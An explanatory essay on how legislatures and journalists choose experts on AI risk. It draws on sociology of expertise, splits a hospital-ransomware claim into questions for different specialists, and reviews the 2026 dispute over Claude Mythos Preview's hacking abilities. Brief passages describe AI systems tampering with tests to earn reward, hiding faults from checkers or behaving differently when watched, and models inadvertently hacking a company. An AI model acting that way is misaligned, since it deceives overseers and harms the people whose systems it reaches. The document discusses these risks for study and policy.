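# Who counts as an expert on AI risk: how journalists, legislatures and standards bodies choose, and how the disciplines dispute it

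## What expertise on AI risk is, and which fields claim it

An aide to a legislative committee has five seats to fill at a hearing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the same number as at one hearing in September 2026. The candidates are a professor who trains language models, a virologist, a consultant whom companies pay to break into their own networks, a researcher who studies how AI systems might escape human control, and a sociologist who documents discrimination by hiring software. Choosing all five would leave no seat for the companies that build AI systems. Some of the candidates also doubt that others know much about AI risk. No licence, degree or professional body settles who may speak on the subject.

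Expertise on AI risk is hard to define partly because "AI risk" is a loose name for several dangers, and different people know about each. The dangers considered here are cyber risk, biological risk and alignment risk.

Cyber risk is the risk that AI makes attacks on computer systems easier, cheaper or more frequent. An attacker has to find a flaw in software, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to gain access), get it to the target, and move through the network without being detected. An AI model might help with any of these steps. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaw first, so people in the field disagree about which side gains and how much.

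Biological risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Written instructions cover only part of that job, because growing a virus also takes tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. The dispute is therefore mostly about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine and a textbook. A model could pass every written virology exam and still give novices little uplift if they can't do the laboratory work.

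Alignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, up to loss of human control over it. It can arise without an attacker, because engineers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and what scores well can differ from what they wanted. For example, a system rewarded when software passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but the severe version of the risk concerns a system capable enough to hide the mismatch from the people checking it. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces the worry to the early days of cybernetics and to a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people.

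Five groups claim expertise on AI risk. Machine-learning researchers build and train models. They can change one part of the training, rerun it and see how the model's behaviour changes, which lets them tell a fault that is easy to fix from one that comes with the method. AI safety researchers study how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them come from machine learning, so the two groups overlap, but safety researchers have more practice looking for failures a system might conceal. For instance, they test whether a model behaves differently when it can detect that someone is checking.

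AI ethics researchers study how AI harms particular groups and rights, through discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses, for example. Wang shows that policymakers only sometimes count these harms as "AI safety". These researchers can go to a welfare office that uses an automated system and find out who it has made worse off, which few people in the other groups have the methods or contacts to do. Security practitioners, who work in information security (infosec), attack or defend computer systems. When a model finds a flaw, they can judge whether it is useful to an attacker, who may have easier ways in. Domain scientists specialise in the field where a harm would occur, such as virology for biological risk. They have done work close to the dangerous kind and know which step newcomers usually get wrong.

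### Boundary work

Members of each group have something to gain from persuading the aide not to consult another group. Sociologists call such efforts boundary work, a term for how members of a field try to define who and what belongs to it, and so who may speak with its authority. The term comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), he studied how scientists distinguish science from other activities when they describe it to the public and to politicians, whereas philosophers had long looked for the features that set science apart, without agreeing on any. He also examined what scientists gain by drawing the line, which can include research money, teaching posts and the standing to appear as experts in court and at hearings.

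Gieryn found boundary work on three kinds of occasion. One is expansion, when members of a field want authority that another occupation holds. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, wanted public support for science and saw clergymen and engineers as obstacles. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. Another occasion is the protection of autonomy, when members of a field want to keep outsiders from controlling it. In 1982, when American officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that the leaks came from technology, not from basic science at universities. It also reminded legislators how much technology depended on basic science.

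The remaining form is expulsion, which Gieryn's paper calls monopolisation. Some members of a field keep its authority for themselves by calling their rivals impostors. His example is phrenology in Edinburgh in the early 1800s. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the bumps on a skull therefore reveal a person's character. Their leading advocate in the city, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists and their allies replied that Combe had a religious and political mission, and that the theory was too vague to test. Combe had predicted that the part of the brain supposed to govern sexual appetite would be larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured it and found it larger in women, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

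They also argued over who was fit to judge. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the anatomists had already declared their contempt for it and could not be fair, and he told audiences to examine nature for themselves. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the city's School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and Combe never got a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

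Gieryn explicitly declines to accuse anyone of bad faith. Science is both theoretical and practical, and speakers' interests only guide which side they emphasize. Boundary work also doesn't show that the boundary is in the wrong place. The anatomists had careers to protect, but phrenology was still mostly wrong. Gieryn supposed that disciplines within science also do boundary work against one another, though none of his cases mainly tested that. If they do, a security practitioner who tells the aide that AI researchers have never defended a network is doing boundary work, and may also be right.

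### What experts have that others lack

Judging who is right to draw a line, and where, requires an account of what expertise is. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, asked why anyone should value scientists' advice more than other people's. Three decades of research had shown that scientists settle controversies partly by ordinary social means, which made it hard to argue that people should trust them because they have special access to the truth. Collins and Evans answered that people who have worked on a problem for years gain real expertise from the experience, with or without a certificate.

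They distinguished levels of expertise by thinking about their own fieldwork among physicists. A sociologist starts with no expertise in the field. After long immersion, a good one gains interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without being able to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself, which here means writing exploits, culturing viruses or training models. The difference matters to the aide because a hearing consists of talk, and a person with only interactional expertise can talk very well.

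Collins and Evans worried about defining experts too narrowly as well as too broadly. A narrow definition wastes knowledge, and their example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose hills were contaminated by radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. Brian Wynne, the sociologist who studied the case, found that the farmers knew a great deal about how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on those hills. They had also farmed beside a nuclear plant for decades, but government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans considered the farmers experts without certificates, whose contributory expertise exceeded the scientists' in some respects. The farmers did not need to learn the scientists' language for the two groups to combine their knowledge, because the scientists could have learned the farmers' language instead. AIDS activists in San Francisco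 also struggled to be heard, until they learned the science well enough to argue with researchers.

Counting too many people as experts does a different kind of harm. In two crash tests in 1984, the public saw everything but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented that as proof of safety. Specialists noticed that the wagon carrying the flask had no wheels, which could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and that there were no rails beyond the crash site, which could have pierced the flask. In December, two American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to resist fire. Viewers saw a fireball and newspapers reported a failure, although the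 crash was more severe than planned and much of the fuel had not burned.

Collins and Evans separated specialists from everyone else, a group that includes most scientists. They placed a "core-set" at the centre of any live controversy. These are the people who have done the relevant experiments or developed the relevant theory, and there are often only a dozen of them, or half a dozen groups. Scientists just outside the core-set tend to be more certain than those inside, because they learn about the work in simplified form. On this view, an eminent computer scientist who has never worked on the question before the committee counts as a well-read citizen rather than a specialist. That seems a little harsh, but they also allowed for "referred expertise": someone who has contributed to one field may understand what contributing to a related one involves, and can manage such work better as a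 result. They left open how much weight each kind of expertise should get.

### Is drawing the line a political act?

The main objection is that nobody can identify the experts without first deciding what the question is, and that this decision is political. Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, raises this objection against Collins and Evans, who took the farmers he studied to be asking for a share in answering a technical question. Wynne holds that members of the public who disagree with experts are often disputing what the issue is and which concerns count. Calling a dispute over a new technology a "risk issue" assumes that risk is what people care about, and so makes anyone who still objects look ignorant of the science. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, a study of how governments use scientific advice, adds that policymakers now mostly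 ask questions that no single discipline is competent to answer. They want experts to exercise judgment under uncertainty, so she argues that the public must be able to hold the advisory body itself to account, as well as check the data and the experts for bias.

Collins and Evans had anticipated some of this. They admitted that their line rests on a preference for a society in which people with experience of a specialism judge what is true within it. They also used a thought experiment to separate expertise from political rights. Suppose London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the disaster and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' right to a say, while the farmers would have kept all of the expertise. Collins and Evans used Edinburgh again to argue that, although historical work had shown that city politics influenced what researchers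 there concluded about the brain, it does not follow that the researchers ought to have consulted the politicians.

In the later *Politics of the Third Wave and Elective Modernism*, Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel conceded that Collins and Evans's earlier paper had a "political vacuum" at its heart. They advise asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable, publicizing the answers as widely as possible, and then accepting that the decision is always political.

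This reply seems right for a question like whether a given model would help a novice grow a virus, because the committee's politics have no bearing on who knows the answer. It is much less helpful for deciding which question to ask. The ethics researcher would look like an outsider at a hearing called "Catastrophic risks from AI", as would the virologist at one called "AI and civil rights", before anyone had weighed any evidence. The aide, or whoever instructs the aide, is responsible for the choice of title, because no theory of expertise determines it.

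### Why AI risk is harder than medicine or engineering

No one needs a licence to present themselves as an expert on AI risk. Governments do license doctors and many engineers, and can revoke those licences, so they have done much of the screening before a hearing on surgery or bridges begins. A licence is a crude signal of expertise, and Collins and Evans would rank experience above it, but it does keep some people out.

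Track records are also short. A surgeon may have performed thousands of operations, but ChatGPT appeared only in 2022, and models have changed so much since then that experience with an early one may be of little use in judging later ones.

Most of the severe harms have not happened, which affects the five groups unequally. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so security practitioners regularly find out when they are wrong. Researchers can interview victims of discrimination by automated systems. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for pandemics started with a model's help or systems that escaped human control. An aide who insists on a record of confirmed findings will tend to pick people who study harms that have already occurred, whether or not those are the largest. Without that requirement, though, the aide will find it hard to tell careful forecasters from those who are merely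 confident.

Collins and Evans distinguish between unsettled disputes that specialists will probably resolve with enough experiments and disputes about a unique course of events. In some of the latter, such as global warming, the outcome also depends on what people decide to do. The question of whether today's models improve novices' performance in a laboratory looks like the first kind. Whether people will lose control of later systems looks more like global warming, and the committee should not expect the experts to agree before it has to act.

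Finally, companies hold much of the evidence. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have the training data, the unreleased models and the records of how customers misuse the released ones. Drug companies also hold their own trial data, but regulators can demand it before a drug goes on sale. On many questions about AI, part of the core-set works inside a handful of firms, and outsiders study what those firms choose to publish or open to them. If the aide invites no one from a laboratory, the committee may hear from five people who have not seen the evidence. A laboratory employee may have seen it, but their employer has a stake in how it is interpreted.

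## Splitting a risk claim into questions that different experts can answer

Suppose a witness tells the committee, "This model will let criminals shut down hospitals." Whether that is true depends on facts about hospital networks, criminals and patients as well as AI. Nobody on the aide's list knows all of these facts, so asking only someone who works on AI, the obvious choice, would not be enough.

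A useful first step is to rewrite the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "Let" might mean that the model makes an attack possible, or only cheaper, and "shut down" might mean a day of cancelled appointments or a month without computers. One usable version is that within a year, criminals using this model will force at least one hospital in the region to work without its computers for a week, and at least one patient will die as a result. It is worth checking this version with the witness before the hearing, in case they meant something else.

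This version mixes questions of capability (what can the model do?), likelihood (will anyone try it, and will it work?) and harm (what happens to people if it does?). It also raises a question of value that no measurement can settle, which is what the committee should do about a risk of that size.

### The hospital claim, link by link

What a model can do in tests is a question for the people who test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and directs models to break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had taken over its hardest range in every completed run without human help. An older model failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the faster model's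 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but only on a test network.

**Do the results carry over to real networks?** Security practitioners know more about this, especially those who have worked on hospital systems. As Zorz recounts, AISI listed many differences between its range and a real company. Nobody was watching the range for intruders, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range also lacked real users and the old systems found in most organisations, either of which could make a real network harder or easier to attack. Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, add that models do best on software like that in their training data. Medical devices mostly run other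 software, though an attacker who knows the devices could make up for that. A practitioner could offer evidence from authorised break-ins at real hospitals.

**How fast do defenders repair flaws?** Hospital IT staff have the records for hospitals. A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, reported by CyberScoop in May 2026, found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers already exploit. A UK government case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), describes work on applying frontier models to the government's own cyber defence.

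Criminologists, police and threat-intelligence analysts, who track criminal groups, can use case files, seized messages and payment records to answer **who would want to attack**. Model testers have no special knowledge of this. Criminals already have a motive, because ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, is a business. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from stealing data to deliberately disrupting care to pressure hospitals into paying. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports a count that includes incidents missing from federal records. The analyst has to judge whether a new model would bring in more criminals, or change the habits of those whose present methods work well enough.

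**What an outage does to patients.** Clinicians and health economists study this. In a working paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay noted that a week of less treatment might do no harm, because hospitals often overtreat. They matched ransomware attacks to the records of Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. The published version, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week. It also reports that among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths there rose by 34–38%. This increase is relative, so if 3 in 100 such patients would otherwise have died, about 4 did.

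The working paper also notes that many attacks reportedly caused little or no disruption. When the WannaCry ransomware spread through Britain's National Health Service in 2017, infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across the service. A clinician can also say which patients are most at risk. Straw and colleagues single out those for whom minutes matter, such as stroke patients, and those whose treatment depends on digital equipment, such as cancer patients. They complain that most researchers who study hospital cyberattacks take a technical view and say little about patients.

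### Putting numbers on the chain

The probabilities below are invented to show the method. Each is the chance that a link holds if all the links above it hold. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 4%. The last column shows how that 4% changes as one link's probability varies across its range and the others stay at their best guesses.

| Link | Best guess | Plausible range | Result across the range |
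|---|---|---|---|
| The model can take over a well-defended test network | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 3.4–4.2% |
| It can do the same to a real hospital network | 0.5 | 0.2–0.8 | 1.5–6.0% |
| A hospital in the region stays vulnerable long enough | 0.6 | 0.3–0.9 | 1.9–5.7% |
| Criminals get the model and use it on that hospital within the year | 0.2 | 0.02–0.8 | 0.4–15% |
| The outage lasts a week and kills at least one patient | 0.7 | 0.4–0.9 | 2.2–4.9% |

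The model tester's answer hardly matters here, while the criminologist's could make the risk negligible or alarming. Doubling the estimate for any link doubles the result, so each expert's importance depends on how much they could plausibly change the estimate for their own link. If the aide has one seat left, it should go to the expert who can narrow the widest range of estimates.

The ranges are also invented, but there is some evidence that the uncertainty is mainly about the number of attackers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop led by superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction), and then estimated again. They disagreed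 much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. Murray and colleagues point out that quantities have no upper limit, which might fully explain the difference. The experts' field may also matter, because how many people turn to crime is not mainly a cybersecurity question.

Criminals were disrupting hospitals before the model existed, so the 4% includes risk that the model did not add. Murray and colleagues therefore begin with a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. If the same criminals would have had a 3% chance with their old tools, the model has added one percentage point.

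### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying the experts' estimates gives the wrong answer if they treat the links as independent when they aren't. Suppose half the region's hospitals run their computers badly. At those hospitals, the model has a 90% chance of getting in, and there is a 90% chance that nobody repairs the flaw in time. At the well-run half, both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 50% across all hospitals, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true figure is 41%, because the hospitals that are easier to break into are also less likely to repair the flaw in time. It would be higher still if criminals looked for badly run hospitals.

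If one link holds, another may become less likely to hold. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, so an alarming test result may speed up repairs. The remedy is to ask each expert to assume that the earlier links hold, as Murray and colleagues did for the steps of an attack. The aide would then ask the hospital's IT manager "If a model could break into your network, would you notice and fix the flaw in time?" rather than "How good is your security?"

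The other problem is that a chain describes only one route to the harm. A model that can't break into a hospital network might still write an email that tricks a nurse into giving up a password. The HIPAA Journal (2026), summarising Verizon's figures for healthcare, reports that software flaws made up 20% of the ways attackers got in and phishing emails 14%. In November 2026, a hospital in Guadeloupe postponed surgeries and suspended some cancer treatments after a suspected ransomware attack, and investigators were examining whether the attackers came in through an IT supplier (Antoniuk, 2026).

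If the direct route has a 4% chance, phishing 3% and a supplier 2%, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98), or about 9%, more than double the figure for the direct route alone. Anyone who wants a small number can get one by describing a single route in more and more steps. Engineers guard against this with a fault tree, which starts from the harm and works back to every combination of causes that could produce it (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

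### Questions for the wrong person

The most common mistake is probably to let an expert on one part of a risk claim speak for all of it. A reporter asks a model tester whether the model broke into the network, and then whether hospitals are in danger. The tester is an expert on the first question but an informed layperson on the second, and both the tester and the reporter may miss the difference. An emergency doctor who has worked through a ransomware attack can make the same mistake when asked what AI will do next.

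A related mistake is to treat a test score as a forecast of harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that an assessment also has to cover whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. They judged that models used as hacking assistants posed only a moderate risk. That judgement concerned the models of early 2025 and is now out of date, but their argument still holds. AISI itself calls one of its measures, the length of task a model can complete, an "inexact" predictor of performance.

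People also mistake the limits of a test for the limits of the model. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that its ranges had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Any reassurance readers took from this would have been short-lived, because other models solved the hardened range less than eight months later.

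Technical experts can't settle some questions at all. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that standard, but engineering alone can't establish that one in a billion is the right number. In AI, Schneier and Lie argue that a private company should not decide alone who gets access to a powerful model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Their knowledge of security helps them see what a company might miss, but who should decide is a question about democracy, on which a hospital patient has as much standing as they do. Whether existing law would let a regulator block a release is a question for a lawyer.

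Value judgements also enter technical work without being stated. Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, while acknowledging that cyberattacks can kill people. Measuring harm this way is reasonable for ransomware attacks on small companies, but much less so for attacks on hospitals.

### Who answers for the whole?

A committee that follows this advice could get five careful answers and still not know how serious the overall risk is, because each expert can decline responsibility for the total. The chain of questions above also leaves out harm to neighbouring hospitals, and none of the five experts is responsible for noticing the gap. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a healthcare organisation that was under attack for a month.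 Neither department was attacked, but both had more ambulances arriving, longer waits and more patients leaving before being seen. The working paper by McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at such neighbouring hospitals, but estimated that attacks on roughly 4% of US hospitals had spillover effects in a quarter of local hospital markets.

The claim is still worth splitting despite this, but someone should put the experts' answers back together. Risk analysts can draw the chain, look for missing routes and check each expert's assumptions. They can also estimate the overall uncertainty by sampling thousands of random values from each expert's range and seeing how the totals spread. Forecasters are used to starting from how often something has happened before, and some have published track records that the aide can check. Either kind of generalist needs enough interactional expertise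 in several fields to ask a hospital engineer the right question and recognise an evasive answer. Murray and colleagues note a lack of experts who know both AI and the field where the harm would occur.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and say they published numbers to help experts find out where they disagree. So the aide can fairly ask anyone who offers an overall probability what number they gave each link and where it came from. Without those answers, the committee can't check the overall probability, though it may still be right.

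The same division works for other claims about AI risk:

| Question | Who to ask | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can the model do in a test? | Model testers, machine-learning researchers | Test results, with the conditions and safeguards stated |
| Capability: does that carry over to the real setting? | People who work there, such as security practitioners or virologists | Trials in realistic conditions, past incidents |
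| Likelihood: would anyone try? | Criminologists, police, intelligence analysts | Case files, counts of past attempts |
| Likelihood: would defences stop it? | People who run the defences, such as hospital IT staff | Repair times, results of exercises |
| Harm: what would happen to people? | Clinicians, epidemiologists, economists | Outcomes of similar events |
| The whole: how large is the risk? | Risk analysts, forecasters | A number for each link, and its source |
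| Law: what may a government or company do? | Lawyers | Statutes, court rulings |
| Value: how much risk is acceptable, and who decides? | Legislators and the public | Reasons, including those of the people who would bear the risk |

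## Cyber risk: AI laboratories and security practitioners

Model testers and network defenders know about different links in a chain like the hospital one, and in 2026 they argued publicly about how much one model had changed the risk. On 7 April Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Several governments treated the news as urgent, but many security practitioners thought the response was out of proportion. Both camps included people who do this work for a living, and both had commercial interests.

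### What Anthropic claimed and what people had checked

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence. It reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment on known flaws in Firefox, in which Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

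Outsiders could check little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents describing some of the flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the two match.

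The figure of "thousands" was partly a projection. Professional contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were as good, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware objected to basing such a large claim on 198 reviews.

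The sample of 198 reports is large enough that, if they had been picked at random, the true rate of agreement would probably be within five percentage points of 89%. But Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings first, so the sample was not random. Agreement about severity also leaves out false alarms, as Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in their essay on Schneier on Security. Researchers had found that similar models which caught nearly every real flaw also reported convincing but nonexistent flaws in code that had already been repaired.

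Anthropic gave better figures on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), after the programme described below. By then, reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The worry about false alarms was therefore mostly unfounded, at least for the reports that reached a reviewer, but the earlier 89% agreement on severity did not hold in the larger set.

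Most findings still had no outside reviewer. The May column below comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), which used figures from Echo, a software security vendor. The November column comes from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and includes flaws found by the company's other models.

| Findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
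|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for this. Anthropic calls the number of repairs a more reliable measure than the share of reports judged real, though a slow one.

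### Project Glasswing and the official reaction

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could repair their software before attackers got a comparable one. Its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

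In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's testers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that their main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them. Much of the later argument did not distinguish between the two abilities.

Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger from Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Banks' IT staff worked through scores of weaknesses in their systems. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models after safety testing. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, while other parts of the US government were pressing for access to the model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute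 IAPS, urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a national security risk requiring urgent action. In June, agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that the timeline for AI-powered cyberattacks was months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

### The practitioners' case

The practitioners Reuters interviewed did not think the model was a fraud. Isaac Evans, who founded and runs the security firm Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance". But Evans also saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers", and thought policymakers' reaction went far beyond what anyone knew about how the model's abilities would carry over to real attacks.

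Their best argument is that defenders already have a backlog of flaws to repair. One researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI had been finding more flaws than defenders could deal with "for months if not years". The hard part is working out which reports are real, deciding which matter most, and repairing the flaws without breaking the system. An organisation with a thousand known but unrepaired flaws is not obviously much worse off when someone finds another thousand.

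Attackers did not seem to need the help, either. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official now at Halcyon, told Reuters that ransomware attacks were happening in under an hour and that most threats involved no AI. A criminal who can get in with a stolen password has little reason to pay for a search for new flaws. Using Mythos well also required a lot of computing power and carefully built software around the model. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, compared an unprepared user to someone who has only ridden a bike and is handed a Formula One car.

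Schneier and Lie wrote that the security company Aisle had replicated many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If so, keeping Mythos from the public protected less than it appeared to, and the change officials were reacting to in April had happened earlier.

Most of these critics work for companies that sell security. Semgrep sells tools that search code for flaws, so a general-purpose model that does the same might be a competitor. Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, and Aisle has an interest in showing that its methods work without Anthropic's best model. Cisco sells security products and, as a Glasswing partner, relied on Anthropic for access. It is hard to say which way these interests bias them, because frightened customers also buy more security. Anthropic was also selling a product, and Reuters observed that the way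 the company presented Mythos had raised both alarm and its own stature.

### The laboratories' case

Laboratory staff had seen evidence that their critics had not. In April, outsiders were arguing from the fewer than 1% of flaws that Anthropic could describe, and most had never used Mythos. The core-set (the few people who have done the relevant work themselves) on what the model could do consisted of Anthropic's testers, their contractors, AISI and some Glasswing partners. Security practitioners had the advantage of knowing real networks, which Anthropic's testers had mostly not defended.

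The laboratories could also point to the speed of change. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A practitioner still relying on that assessment in April would have been wrong. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter followed several breaches involving advanced models, including one in July in which OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Days later OpenAI rated its new model, Astra, at its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest abilities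 to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The laboratories also argue that exploiting a serious flaw used to take rare expertise, so if a model supplies that expertise, the number of capable attackers grows even if the best ones gain nothing. Kaiser's point about how criminals work today does not answer this argument. Anthropic's engineers were not typical novices, since they write software for an AI company and their colleagues had built the system that ran the model. But the anonymous researcher who talked to Reuters agreed that Mythos could work from simpler instructions than its predecessors. Nick Adam of State Street, a financial company, expected someone to solve the computing problem "pretty quickly".

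### What later evidence settled

The laboratories were right about models' ability to exploit flaws, at least in tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index in its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, but several of the tests they relied on had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received.

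AISI had found much the same in April. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version managed 6 of 10 and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Practitioners could fairly reply that nobody was defending these networks, or the hardened range that OpenAI's models solved in December.

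The practitioners did better on finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This doesn't prove a leap in AI capability, because Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

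Aisle's replication is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Epoch AI described the result more carefully, saying that small models could "recognize" several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program. Mozilla's results also favour Anthropic. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, though a more thorough search would also have raised the number. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its practical advantage over older models was unclear.

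In July, Anthropic showed that the model could also find weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering HAWK as a standard. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the model's work took about 60 hours. The result supports the laboratories' claim that AI can find weaknesses experts have missed. It is not evidence on whether hospitals are in more danger, because no working system used HAWK.

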